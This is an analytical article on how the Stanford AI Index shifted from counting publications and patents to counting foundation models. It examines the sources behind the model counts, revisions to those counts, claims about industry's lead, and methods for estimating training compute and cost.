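# How the Stanford AI Index Turned to Foundation Models, 2022–2024

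## What the AI Index is and what its 2022 edition measured

The AI Index is an annual statistical report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Each edition is named for the year it is published and mostly describes the year before. Its staff gather and chart figures on research, technical performance, investment, jobs, education and law, largely from outside organizations. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* says the index has been cited by major newspapers and by policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

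In 2022 the chapter on research and development covered papers, patents, conference attendance and software libraries. By 2024 its longest section covered who built individual AI models, how much computation their training took, and how much it cost.

### Origins, committee and data

The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that began in December 2014. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research designed AI100 so that a panel of experts would reassess the field roughly every five years for at least a century. The first panel reported in September 2016. AI100 then started the Index, which *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes as an ongoing tracking effort with annual reports on the volume of AI activity, technical progress and effects on society. The first AI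 Index came out in December 2017.

Barbara Grosz, who had chaired AI100's standing committee, and Peter Stone, who had chaired its first panel, also described how people close to the project saw the technology at the time. They wrote that AI applications relied on specialized methods, each for its own domain, and that a general-purpose AI that could be put into any device "remains science fiction." If every application needs its own research program, any single model is fairly unimportant, and counting papers seems a reasonable way to follow the field.

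The editors restate the Index's mission each year. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) defines it as providing "unbiased, rigorously vetted, and globally sourced data" to policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. Ten organizations supplied data for that edition. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was the most important for the research chapter. Others included LinkedIn, McKinsey Global Institute, Bloomberg Government, the Computing Research Association and MLCommons, which runs speed tests of AI hardware.

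A steering committee leads the Index. In 2022 it had nine members, with Jack Clark and Ray Perrault as co-directors. The edition lists these affiliations:

- Clark: the AI company Anthropic and the OECD
- Perrault: the research institute SRI International
- James Manyika: Google and the University of Oxford
- Yoav Shoham, the founding director: Stanford and AI21 Labs, which builds language models
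- Juan Carlos Niebles: Stanford and the software company Salesforce
- Erik Brynjolfsson, John Etchemendy and Michael Sellitto: Stanford
- Terah Lyons: no affiliation given

The Index already had ties to AI companies by 2020. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) names Google, OpenAI and AI21 Labs among its sponsors, and Clark worked at OpenAI when the paper appeared. These ties mattered little while the Index counted journal articles, but they mattered more from 2023, when the committee started choosing which companies' models to chart.

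### Models, parameters and compute

A *model*, as used here, is a large collection of numbers, called *parameters*, that determine how the model turns an input into a prediction. Training adjusts those numbers to fit a body of data. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM, from 2022, has 540 billion. A *system* is a program or product that people use. The 2024 edition gives GPT-4 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. The 2023 edition used the two words more or less interchangeably.

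*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The total rises with the size of the model and the amount of training data. The measure is useful partly because it puts language models and image models on the same scale, even though no single test could compare what they do.

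This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second, and the Index's footnotes mix up the two. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) defines FLOP as a measure of a device's performance. The next year's edition defines it correctly but then refers to a model's "FLOP rate." The charts in both editions plot the total.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a paper from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, introduced the term *foundation model* in August 2021, about seven months before the 2022 Index came out. The term means a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many different tasks. The center chose the word "foundation" to stress that such models are central yet incomplete, since many applications depend on one model that developers must still adapt to each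 task. The center also warned that every adapted version inherits the original model's defects.

### The research chapter of March 2022

The 2022 chapter begins by describing AI research as unusually open. Thousands of papers that are free to read appear each year, researchers share findings at conferences, and developers build on free software libraries. Such a field can be measured from its public output, and the chapter takes this approach throughout. It has no section on models, training compute or training cost.

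Publications take up the most space. CSET merged six collections of scholarly literature, including Web of Science, Microsoft Academic Graph and the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, and used a classifier to find English-language work on AI. The count rose from 162,444 publications in 2010 to 334,497 in 2021. In 2021, about half were journal articles, 21.5% were conference papers and 17% were preprints in online repositories.

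The chapter then breaks the papers down by sector. Educational institutions accounted for 59.6% of the 2021 publications and companies for 5.2%, while about a fifth were of unknown origin. Measured by papers, AI research was mainly a university activity, but the following year's model counts put industry far ahead. The two findings are compatible because a company can train a leading model and publish only one paper about it, or none.

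Comparisons between countries depended heavily on the measure used. China published more journal articles than the United States (31.0% of the world total against 13.7%) and more conference papers (27.6% against 16.9%). But American conference papers drew 29.5% of citations, compared with 15.3% for Chinese ones, and the United States also led in repository preprints.

The remaining measures were patents, conference attendance and software:

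- **Patents.** Using data from CSET and the firm 1790 Analytics, the chapter reports about 141,000 AI patent filings in 2021, more than 30 times the 2015 figure.
- **Conferences.** Sixteen major conferences drew about 88,800 people in 2021. Most met online, where organizers found attendance hard to measure; the International Conference on Machine Learning reported visitors to its sessions as a stand-in.
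- **GitHub stars.** Users of the code-sharing site GitHub can mark a project with a star, and the chapter treats stars as a sign of popularity. Google's TensorFlow library had about 161,000, roughly three times as many as the next library.

These older measures are less solid than their long time series suggest. For example, the 2022 edition puts the number of AI publications in 2021 at about 334,000. The 2023 edition, for which CSET added Chinese-language papers, puts it at 496,000. The 2024 edition, after CSET changed both its sources and its method, implies about 240,000, with Chinese-language papers still included. The 2024 editors advise caution, but they also write that the numbers "differ slightly" from the previous year's, which understates a fall of about half.

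The patent figures changed even more. According to CSET data, China's share of AI patents granted was about 6% for 2021 in the 2022 edition and 61% for 2022 in the 2024 edition. A real change of that size within a year is hard to believe, so most of the difference probably comes from how CSET identified or assigned the patents, though the 2024 patent section contains no warning about this. The later model counts have serious problems, but the measures that preceded them were not stable either.

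Large language models appear in the 2022 edition mainly in two chapters. The technical performance chapter covers tests of English comprehension, and AI systems already beat the human baseline on some of them. A new chapter on technical AI ethics looks at bias and at toxic text from large models. In Stanford HAI's announcement of the edition, *The 2022 AI Index* (2022), the chapter's co-author Helen Ngo explained the addition by saying that as AI systems become more capable, it becomes critical to measure the ways they can perpetuate harm.

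The 2022 edition also reported training costs, under hardware. Training an image classification system had become 63.6% cheaper since 2018, and the editors' headline was that AI "becomes more affordable." A year later they reported that large language models were getting bigger and more expensive. Both statements can be true, because the 2022 figure tracks the cost of one fairly standard task rather than the cost of training the largest new models.

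### Three editions compared

| Edition | What the research chapter counts | Main data suppliers | Terms for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Publications, patents, conference attendance, GitHub stars | CSET, 1790 Analytics, conference organizers, GitHub | No section on them; "large language models" elsewhere in the edition |
| April 2023 | Publications, machine learning systems, large models with their compute and cost, conference attendance, GitHub projects and stars | CSET, Epoch AI, the Index's own staff, conference organizers, GitHub | "Significant machine learning systems"; "large language and multimodal models" |
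| April 2024 | Publications, patents, notable models, foundation models, training cost, conference attendance, GitHub projects and stars | CSET, Epoch AI, Ecosystem Graphs, conference organizers, GitHub | "Notable machine learning models"; "foundation models" |

Page counts show the change of emphasis. The 2022 chapter has 19 pages on publications and none on models. The 2023 chapter has 25 pages on publications and 15 on models, and the 2024 chapter has 7 on publications and 21 on models.

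Epoch AI, a group of researchers who study and forecast AI development, keeps a database of machine learning models going back to the 1950s. The group did not supply data for the 2022 edition, but the 2023 edition draws on its database, and by 2024 it was working with the Index on the cost estimates. The 2024 edition lists Robi Rahman as both an affiliated researcher of the Index and a contact at Epoch AI.

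In its 2023 section on machine learning systems, the Index team set apart a group of "large language and multimodal models, sometimes called foundation models." (A multimodal model handles more than one kind of material, such as text and images.) A timeline shows 35 of them, from GPT-2 in 2019 to BLOOM in late 2022. According to a footnote, the steering committee selected these models by hand and may have missed some. ChatGPT is mentioned as an example in the text but isn't on the timeline, which includes several Google models and two from AI21 Labs, Jurassic-1-Jumbo and Jurassic-X. Shoham of AI21 Labs and Manyika of Google were still on the committee. Nothing suggests that they favored their own companies, and a list of large models without Google's would have made little sense, but the Index published no criteria that readers could use to check the selection.

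The 2024 edition groups this material under "Frontier AI Research," with separate parts for *notable models* and foundation models. Epoch AI selects the notable models for their influence, while the foundation models come from Ecosystem Graphs, a catalogue kept by the Stanford center that coined the term "foundation model." Many models belong to both groups. The 2024 editors include size in their definition of foundation models, calling them "exceptionally large," and acknowledge that what counts as frontier research is somewhat subjective.

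ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the Index's turn to foundation models, and the dates fit. HAI announced the 2022 edition on March 16 of that year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. GPT-4 followed on March 14, 2023, a few weeks before the 2023 edition and too late to be included among the 35 models. *Inside The New AI Index* (Stanford HAI, 2024) announced the 2024 edition on April 15. That edition was the first to describe a full year with ChatGPT in public use.

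But the Index team did not give that explanation, or any other direct one. Earlier, Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) had linked that year's changes to a survey of more than 140 readers, who had asked for better coverage of technical performance, diversity and ethics, and differences between countries. The 2023 and 2024 introductions list what is new without explaining why the research chapter needed it. The 2024 editors write only that they have "broadened our scope" to cover essential trends more extensively.

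The later editions offer some partial justifications. In their 2023 letter, Clark and Perrault observe that new large-scale models had been coming out every month, and they urge readers to ask who is deploying AI, since a small set of private companies increasingly defines it. The section on training cost opens with the widespread speculation about what these models cost and the companies' reluctance to discuss it. The 2024 editors sort foundation models by country because they consider them "fairly representative of frontier AI research."

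Concern about computing power predates ChatGPT. In October 2019, the Index held a workshop at Stanford for more than 150 experts on how to measure AI. Mishra and colleagues report that participants in the research session discussed unequal access to computing power and how its growth was improving AI, particularly in language processing. The Index's leaders therefore knew about these issues more than two years before they published a research chapter with no section on compute.

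## Counting models and the claim that industry leads

The Index bases most of its model counts on Epoch AI's database and Ecosystem Graphs, two lists that other researchers compile. Each list includes only some of the models developers release in a year, so the totals depend on the rules for choosing entries and on when the Index team copied the list.

### The two lists

Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, describes a selection in two steps. To enter the database, a system must have reliable documentation and must learn from data, which rules out hand-written algorithms. It counts as notable if it also meets at least one of these criteria:

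- It improved on the best previous result on a recognized benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks.
- It has more than 1,000 citations.
- It has historical importance.
- It has significant use.

Epoch AI's staff find candidate models in literature reviews, news coverage and the bibliographies of other papers, and outsiders can suggest more. When a developer releases one model in several sizes, Epoch AI usually leaves the smaller versions out of its statistics.

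Few papers published in the summer have 1,000 citations by the winter, so a new model normally has to qualify through a benchmark result or its use. The count also depends on when the Index team copied the database. For the 2023 edition, the team copied it on November 14, 2022, and so missed the last weeks of the year, including the release of ChatGPT. For the 2024 edition, it made the copy on January 1, 2024.

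Ecosystem Graphs, which started in 2023, covers datasets and applications as well as foundation models. The Index team copied it in early January 2024 and sorted the models by who can use them:

- **No access.** Only the developer can use the model, as with Google's PaLM-E.
- **Limited access.** Outsiders can send the model requests, often through an API (an interface for other programs), but cannot download it. GPT-4 is the example.
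- **Open.** The developer publishes the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, so that others can run and modify it. The example is Meta's Llama 2.

The two lists are not fully independent. Epoch AI lists Ecosystem Graphs as one of its sources for models, and in February 2024 it added a column that uses the Stanford catalogue to mark foundation models.

### Assigning a sector and a country

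Epoch AI determines a model's sector from its authors' employers. It counts a model as a collaboration between industry and academia only if at least 30% of the authors come from each. A paper with eight company researchers and two professors therefore counts as industry, but one with seven and three counts as a collaboration. Smaller categories cover governments and research collectives such as the Allen Institute for AI.

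The rule for countries is much looser, because a model counts for a country if even one author is at an institution there. A model with nine authors at American institutions and one at a Chinese institution counts once for each country. In the 2024 edition, the counts for the ten countries in the chart add up to 109, although the whole list for that year has only 89 models.

The Index team goes by the country of the authors' employer, although the 2023 editors refer to the authors' "nationality." For international organizations, the team uses the country where they are headquartered unless the paper gives a more specific location.

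The 2023 edition also counts authors by country, and its highlights mistakenly present one of these figures as a share of models. They state that American institutions produced 54% of the world's large language and multimodal models in 2022. The chart behind that figure shows the American share of authors across the models on the steering committee's list, which depends on how many people sign each paper.

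### The counts for 2022 and 2023

Stanford HAI reported 38 significant machine learning systems for 2022. Companies produced 32, universities three and research collectives two, and the remaining one was a joint project of industry and academia. The United States had 16, the United Kingdom eight and China three.

The next edition lists 89 notable models for 2023: 51 from industry, 15 from academia, two from governments and 21 joint. The United States had 61, China 15 and France eight. By the published numbers, the gap between industry and academia grew from 29 models to 36, although the editors wrote that it had "slightly narrowed." Industry's share of the total fell from 84% to 57%.

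Ecosystem Graphs listed 149 foundation models for 2023, of which 98 were open, 23 had limited access and 28 had no access. Industry produced 108 (72.5%) and academia 28, while nine were joint and four came from governments. Google released 18. The United States produced 109, China 20 and the United Kingdom eight.

The yearly totals from 2019 to 2023 are 4, 2, 27, 72 and 149. The same chart shows the number of open models, 9 for 2021 and 32 for 2022, which is easy to mistake for the total.

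The editors point out that the number of foundation models grew nearly 38-fold in four years. That growth is measured from only four models in 2019, and the catalogue seems to be missing models from its early years. It lists two for 2020, but the timeline in the 2023 edition shows four for that year: Meena, Turing NLG, GPT-3 and ERNIE-GEN. The growth from 72 to 149 is probably more reliable than any figure that starts in 2019, though the new catalogue may simply have become better at finding models.

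The two lists also differ for 2023. France has eight models on Epoch AI's list of notable models but only one on Stanford's list of foundation models. Industry's share is 57% on Epoch AI's list and 72.5% on Stanford's, perhaps because a small university model can qualify as notable by setting a benchmark record, whereas a foundation model has to be large.

The wording of the openness figures is also loose. According to the 2024 highlights, 65.7% of the new foundation models were "open-source," up from 44.4% in 2022. The data only show that the developers released the weights. Open-source software normally comes with everything needed to rebuild it, which for a model would include the training code. The editors made this distinction a year later, when they began to chart training code separately.

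### How the claim about industry developed

The Index's leaders described AI as an industrial activity before they had any model counts. In a March 2022 post for Stanford HAI, Daniel Zhang and the co-directors, Clark and Perrault, wrote that the "globalization and industrialization of AI" had intensified in 2021. The first evidence they listed was that private investment had more than doubled in a year.

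Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022) found that on nine of the ten benchmarks it covered, the best system had used extra training data, a trend that "implicitly favors private sector actors with access to vast datasets." That was an inference about who could obtain the data, but a year later the editors could point to actual models. Stanford HAI listed "Industry races ahead of academia" first among its main findings for 2023. The editors wrote that universities had released most significant models until 2014, but that leading systems now required data, computing power and money that companies had in greater amounts.

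The qualifier "significant" was soon dropped. IEEE Spectrum (2023) reported 32 "industry-produced machine learning models" in 2022 and only three from academia. Universities train many models every year, but Epoch AI's list at the time included three from 2022.

The 2024 AI Index said that rising training costs had "effectively excluded universities" from building leading foundation models. It described the National AI Research Resource, part of President Biden's executive order on AI, as an attempt to reduce industry's advantage by giving computing power and data to researchers elsewhere.

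The first item in Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), a summary for policymakers, is that the "public sector still lags behind industry in frontier AI development." This goes a little beyond the data, which compare companies with universities, because some of the most productive universities on Epoch AI's list, such as Stanford and MIT, are private.

The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares about $20.4 billion of American public spending on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024 with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone, though private investment pays for much besides research. The case for a public resource depends on how many leading models universities would build if they had more computing power, which none of these figures can show.

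### Papers and models

Universities still publish far more AI research than companies. According to the 2024 edition, educational institutions produced 81.1% of AI publications in 2022, and companies produced 7.9%.

Academia also leads industry in highly cited papers. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* covers the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year. For 2023, 42 came from academia alone, 25 were joint work between academia and industry, and seven came from industry alone, down from 19 in 2022. The editors suggest that company laboratories now publish less often and disclose fewer details, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that companies do less research. Google tied with Tsinghua University for the most top-100 papers of any organization.

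Model counts also leave out university research that doesn't aim to produce a large or record-setting model. "Industry leads" is a reasonable summary of who builds notable models, but it is wrong about AI research in general, according to the Index's own evidence.

"Industry" is also a broad category, so a count by sector cannot show whether a few large firms dominate or many small ones compete. Scientific American quoted Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University who did not work on the Index, welcoming cheap and competitive efforts such as China's DeepSeek. He predicted that teams of two to five people would disrupt the field with new algorithmic ideas. But DeepSeek is a company, so its models add to industry's total just as Google's do.

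### Totals that change after publication

Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database, and the Index publishes a new copy each year. The count for any given year can therefore change a good deal between editions. The 2025 edition and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) both print totals for earlier years:

| Models released in | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
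|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38 | Plotted by sector, without values | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | – | 89 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | – | – | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 95 |

The totals for earlier years come from charts of access type, which the editors warn may not match the other charts exactly. Even so, the number of notable models for 2022 more than doubled after it was first published. One likely reason is that Epoch AI was planning in the fall of 2023 to add 1,000 systems to its database.

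The apparent leap in joint models, from one in 2022 to 21 in 2023, compares figures from two copies of the database, taken before and after a large expansion. The 2024 chart plots revised sector figures for 2022 but prints values only for 2023. The editors call 21 "a new high" compared with the revised series, so the number did rise, but almost certainly not 21-fold. Figures published since then are lower, with five joint models for 2024 and five for 2025.

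The 2025 edition reported that fewer notable models had appeared in 2024 than in 2023, 61 compared with 105, and suggested several causes, including larger training runs and the difficulty of finding new approaches. A year later the totals were 98 and 119. The revision removed more than half of the decline, so the early counts had at least partly misled the editors. The 2026 edition again reports a fall, from 98 to 95, which is too small to mean much before the next revision.

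Late additions can also distort industry's share. In 2025 the editors wrote that nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 came from industry, compared with 60% in 2023. Epoch AI had already added late entries for 2023 but had had less time to do so for 2024. If academic models tend to be added late, industry's share will usually look too high in the newest year.

If Epoch AI kept all 55 industry models from its first count for 2024, industry's share of the revised total is between 56% and 94%. The low figure assumes that none of the 37 net additions came from industry, and the high figure assumes that all of them did. Industry's majority is therefore fairly safe, though the precise figure of 90% is uncertain.

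### Which models get onto the list

Epoch AI has also changed its definition of a notable model. The February 2024 guide had no cost criterion. By October, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) mentioned high training costs as a reason to include a model. Under *Inclusion*, an Epoch AI documentation page from June 2026, a model qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Staff can also add models at their discretion.

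Few universities can meet the cost criterion, so part of the jump in industry's share after 2023 may come from the definition. The size of that effect is hard to determine because many expensive models would have qualified anyway through their use or benchmark results.

The same documentation sets the citation threshold at 5,000, although Epoch AI's database page gives 1,000. A higher threshold could explain why some older totals have fallen. For instance, the number of notable models for 2018 dropped from 51 in the 2025 edition to 37 in the 2026 edition.

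Well-known Western companies probably have an advantage too. Epoch AI watches the leading laboratories and aims to add their most prominent releases within days, but it can take months to add less prominent models. Judging by China's count, the effect may be large. The 2025 edition gave China 15 notable models for 2024. The 2026 edition gives it 30 for 2025 and calls this a decline from 2024. If that is right, China's revised figure for 2024 must be above 30, more than double the original 15.

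Epoch AI's list of large-scale models offers a partial check on these counts because it selects models by training compute (a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-3) rather than fame. Epoch's researchers searched news in fifteen languages besides English to find candidates. In October 2024, a quarter of the models on the list were Chinese, compared with about 17% of notable models and 13% of foundation models for 2023. The comparison is rough because the large-scale list spans several years, but it suggests that the other two counts understate China's share.

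Britain had eight significant systems in the first count for 2022, none in the first count for 2024 and one for 2025, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Index puts DeepMind's research under Google in its tallies by organization, and it may have similarly credited DeepMind's systems to the United States in its country data.

The editors have acknowledged most of these weaknesses. In 2024 they wrote that Epoch AI's database might be missing some models but "can reveal trends in relative terms." They also wrote that Ecosystem Graphs might underreport models from countries such as South Korea and China. In 2025 they asked readers to report missing models. They also warned that a count of zero for academia meant only that Epoch AI had not identified any notable academic models, since important papers can take years to gain recognition. The 2026 edition describes the database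 as "not a census."

Incomplete counts can still show relative trends if the gaps stay about the same from year to year. But the coverage, the criteria and the time available for late additions have all changed, so small movements between years deserve little weight. Industry's lead is too large for these problems to explain, and it also appears in Ecosystem Graphs, which selects models by its own criteria.

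### The 2025 and 2026 editions

The two later research chapters rely on Epoch AI's notable models and do not continue the count of foundation models from Ecosystem Graphs, so the 2024 edition's figures for openness have no direct successor.

The first count for 2024 was 61 notable models. Industry produced 55, five were joint projects with academia, and one was a collaboration between industry and government. The United States had 40, China 15 and France three. The total for 2025 was 95, with 87 from industry, five from joint projects, one from academia and two from other sources. The United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea five. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) together accounted for 44% of the models, a concentration that the sector totals don't show.

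The new access categories are finer than the old ones, separating models whose weights anyone may use for any purpose from those with a restricted or noncommercial licence. Of the 61 models from 2024, 20 were available through an API and 24 had downloadable weights, with or without restrictions. In 2025, 45 of 95 were available through an API, and unrestricted weights were the second most common form of release. Training code was much scarcer. Developers withheld it for 80 of the 95 models and released it as open source for four.

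## Estimating training compute and cost

In March 2022 the AI Index reported that AI was becoming more affordable, based on the cost of one standard image task. Two years later Stanford HAI looked at each year's largest models and listed "Frontier models get way more expensive" among the highlights of the report's research chapter.

Stanford HAI charted the lowest cost each year of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The task came from MLPerf, a contest to train systems on standard tasks in the least time. The lowest cost fell from $1,112.60 in 2017 to $4.59 in 2021. The editors describe this as a factor of 223, but the ratio of the two prices is about 242.

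Stanford HAI's headline figure of a 63.6% fall is measured from 2018 and implies a training cost of roughly $12.60 that year, so nearly all of the drop since 2017 came in the first year. MLPerf's contests began in December 2018, so the 2017 price must come from another source, and the slower decline after 2018 is probably the better guide to the trend.

### Training compute

The 2024 edition gives training compute in petaFLOP, a unit of 10¹⁵ operations. By Stanford HAI's figures, AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that helped make graphics chips (GPUs) standard in AI research, took 470 petaFLOP to train. The 2017 Transformer, whose design nearly all current language models share, took 7,400 petaFLOP. Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023, took 50 billion petaFLOP, about 100 million times as much as AlexNet.

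The same edition estimates that the Transformer cost $930 to train and Gemini Ultra $191 million. That works out to about 13 cents per petaFLOP for the Transformer and 0.4 cents for Gemini Ultra. The price of a petaFLOP fell by a factor of about 33, but Gemini Ultra needed nearly seven million times as many petaFLOPs.

When a developer publishes no compute figure, Epoch AI estimates one. Stanford HAI explains in the 2026 edition that Epoch AI either calculates the figure from the hardware and how heavily the developer used it, or counts the operations that the model's design and training data require. If neither is possible, it infers the figure by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

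The number of operations needed to train a language model is fairly easy to estimate. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses a common rule of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the total is about 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

### The first cost estimates

Stanford HAI published its first training cost estimates for large models in 2023, covering 23 of the 35 models on the steering committee's list. If a developer had disclosed its hardware and training time, the Index team multiplied the number of chips by the training time to get chip-hours, then multiplied those by the closest rental price it could find. If the developer had not disclosed the time, the team calculated it by dividing the training compute by the speed of the chips.

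That calculation needs a correction because chips never run at their advertised peak speed throughout a training run. The share of that speed they reach is called *utilization*. The papers that reported it gave values between 30% and 50%, and the team assumed 40% for those that didn't.

The edition doesn't show its calculations for each model, but readers can roughly reconstruct the GPT-3 estimate. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips, which have a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilization, a chip performs 50 trillion a second, or 1.8 × 10¹⁷ an hour. Training would then have taken about 1.7 million chip-hours. The published estimate is $1.80 million, which implies a rental price of about $1 an hour. This seems reasonable, since the appendix gives a V100 price of $0.55 an hour for January 2023 and says the chip probably cost more two years earlier.

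The team labelled each estimate "high", "mid" or "low", which indicates the likely direction of any error but not its size. "Mid" meant a best guess. The $8.01 million estimate for PaLM was "high" because the team had used the prices Google charges its cloud customers, and Google's own costs are probably lower. The estimate for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 was "low" because the team applied a 2023 price to a model published in 2021.

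The chart's estimate for Minerva is misleading for a different reason. Google built Minerva, a model for quantitative reasoning, by training PaLM further. The chart lists its cost as $1.03 million, well below PaLM's and even below GPT-3's, though according to the same chapter Minerva took about nine times as much compute as GPT-3. Most likely the compute figure includes PaLM's original training and the cost covers only the training that Google added. A reader could wrongly conclude that a 540-billion-parameter model can be trained from scratch for about a million dollars. Cottier and colleagues later left out such follow-on models when the original was also in their data.

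The 2023 editors linked to an earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which found that costs had roughly tripled each year between 2009 and 2022. The study was also more explicit about uncertainty, warning that the true cost of a system could be several times larger or smaller than the estimate.

### The 2024 revision

For the next edition, Epoch AI took over the cost research. According to Stanford HAI's appendix, Epoch started with models released since September 2015 and kept those whose training compute was above the median for models from around the same time. This left 138 models, but only 48 had enough public information for a cost estimate.

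The calculation was still chip-hours times a rental price, but the prices were better. The researchers looked up old price lists from Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the Internet Archive and took the discounted rate for customers who commit to three years, from around the time of training. Cottier and colleagues explain that large customers negotiate, and that the three-year rate is on average the closest to what a developer would pay. The 2024 figures are also adjusted for inflation.

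Three large models appear in both editions' charts:

| Model | 2023 estimate (millions of dollars) | 2024 estimate (millions of dollars) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.80 | 4.32 | 2.4 times as high |
| PaLM | 8.01 | 12.39 | 1.5 times as high |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 11.35 | 6.41 | 44% lower |
| GPT-4 | – | 78.35 | – |
| Gemini Ultra | – | 191.40 | – |

Inflation can explain only a small part of these changes. PaLM's estimate rose by half even though the Index team had labelled the old one as probably too high. Megatron-Turing, a joint model by Microsoft and Nvidia, had a higher estimated cost than PaLM in the 2023 edition but only about half PaLM's cost in the 2024 edition.

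The AI Index doesn't explain the revisions model by model. Utilization could account for much of the change to GPT-3's estimate, because assuming 20% instead of 40% would double the chip-hours and raise the old figure to $3.60 million. The revisions show how uncertain these estimates are, though the 2024 chart gives them to the dollar, with GPT-4 at $78,352,034.

The AI Index also reports a "direct correlation" between training cost and training compute. This partly results from the method. When a developer doesn't disclose the training time, the researchers calculate chip-hours from the compute, so a model trained with more compute will almost automatically have a higher estimated cost.

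### Pricing the hardware instead of the rental

A cloud price includes the provider's profit, and the largest developers often own their chips or have private deals. According to the 2024 appendix, true costs may therefore differ. Cottier and colleagues tried to measure what the hardware costs its owner. Two Index staff members, Loredana Fattorini and Nestor Maslej, were co-authors, and the Index supported the work with a grant.

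Their main method is to amortize the hardware. A developer still has its chips when a training run ends, so the run should bear only the value that the chips lost in the meantime. The researchers assume that a chip loses value as newer chips offer more performance for the money, at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. After one year it is worth about 72% of its purchase cost. In simplified form, the formulas are:

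*Value per chip at the start = purchase cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)*

*Amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32*

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 approximates the share of its value that a chip loses in a year. The exact share is 28%, but the difference matters little for runs of a few months. The purchase cost includes a share of the server and the network, and the researchers add the cost of electricity separately.

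Cottier and colleagues, for example, list a 2018 price of $11,458 for the V100. Their allowances for the server and network bring this to about $24,000, and a year later the hardware would be worth about $17,300. By the formula, an hour of training then costs about 64 cents before electricity, while the 2023 edition implies a rental price of about $1.

On this basis, GPT-4 cost $40 million and Gemini Ultra $30 million, including energy. This reverses the order in the 2024 Index, where Gemini Ultra cost more than twice as much as GPT-4. Google makes its own training chips, called TPUs, and doesn't sell them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that each one costs Google about $5,000, by averaging a guess at the manufacturing cost with the price of a comparable GPU. Much of the Index's $191 million estimate for Gemini Ultra therefore reflects what Google would charge a customer for the same computing,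 which makes it a poor guide to what Google spent.

The new figures are also imprecise. The researchers' 90% range for an amortized cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on GPUs, and from 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. These ranges are wide enough that either GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra could have cost more to train.

Few developers have published actual training costs to compare with the estimates. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, the training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, which is much closer to the cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million than to the amortized estimate of $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, the budget suggests about $1.2 million for the final run, which is closer to the amortized estimate of $0.8 million than to the cloud-price estimate of $2 million. Cottier and colleagues recommend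 amortization for individual models because it better reflects how large developers obtain their chips. That is a good argument, but these two cases don't establish which method is more accurate.

### What GPT-4 cost

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that training GPT-4 cost over $100 million. The 2024 edition quotes this on the page before its own chart, which shows $78 million, without reconciling the two. Part of the difficulty is that "training cost" can refer to several different amounts:

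| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Value the hardware lost in the final training run, plus energy (Cottier and colleagues) | $40 million |
| Rent for the same chips over the final run (Stanford HAI) | $78 million |
| Value the hardware lost over the whole of development (Cottier and colleagues) | $90 million |
| Altman's figure | Over $100 million |
| Purchase of the hardware (Cottier and colleagues) | $800 million |

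Development costs more than the final run because developers also pay for experiments, failed attempts, smaller versions and later adjustments. Based on a few documented cases, Cottier and colleagues estimate that development as a whole takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2.

The researchers also estimated the cost of research staff for four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Staff made up 29–49% of the total development cost, hardware 47–64% and energy only 2–6%. Without company shares, which are a large part of pay at AI companies, the staff share falls to 19–33%. These percentages depend on rough assumptions. For most of the models, the researchers counted the contributors named in the model's paper, assumed that each had spent between 5% and 80% of their working time on the model, and applied typical salaries from pay-comparison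 websites. The highest staff share, 49%, was for Gemini Ultra, which names 941 contributors and ran on chips that were cheap for Google.

If hardware was 47–64% of GPT-4's development cost, $90 million of hardware implies a total of about $140–190 million. Altman's figure of "over $100 million" is consistent with that total, but also with a final training run that cost more than the Index estimated. His remark is too vague to show whether he meant the total or the final run.

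The chips' purchase price matters for judging how hard it is to enter the field. A company that wants to train such a model needs access to hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, even if a single run uses up only a small part of their value. Estimates of $40 million or $78 million therefore understate the difficulty, at least for a company that can't rent so many chips at once.

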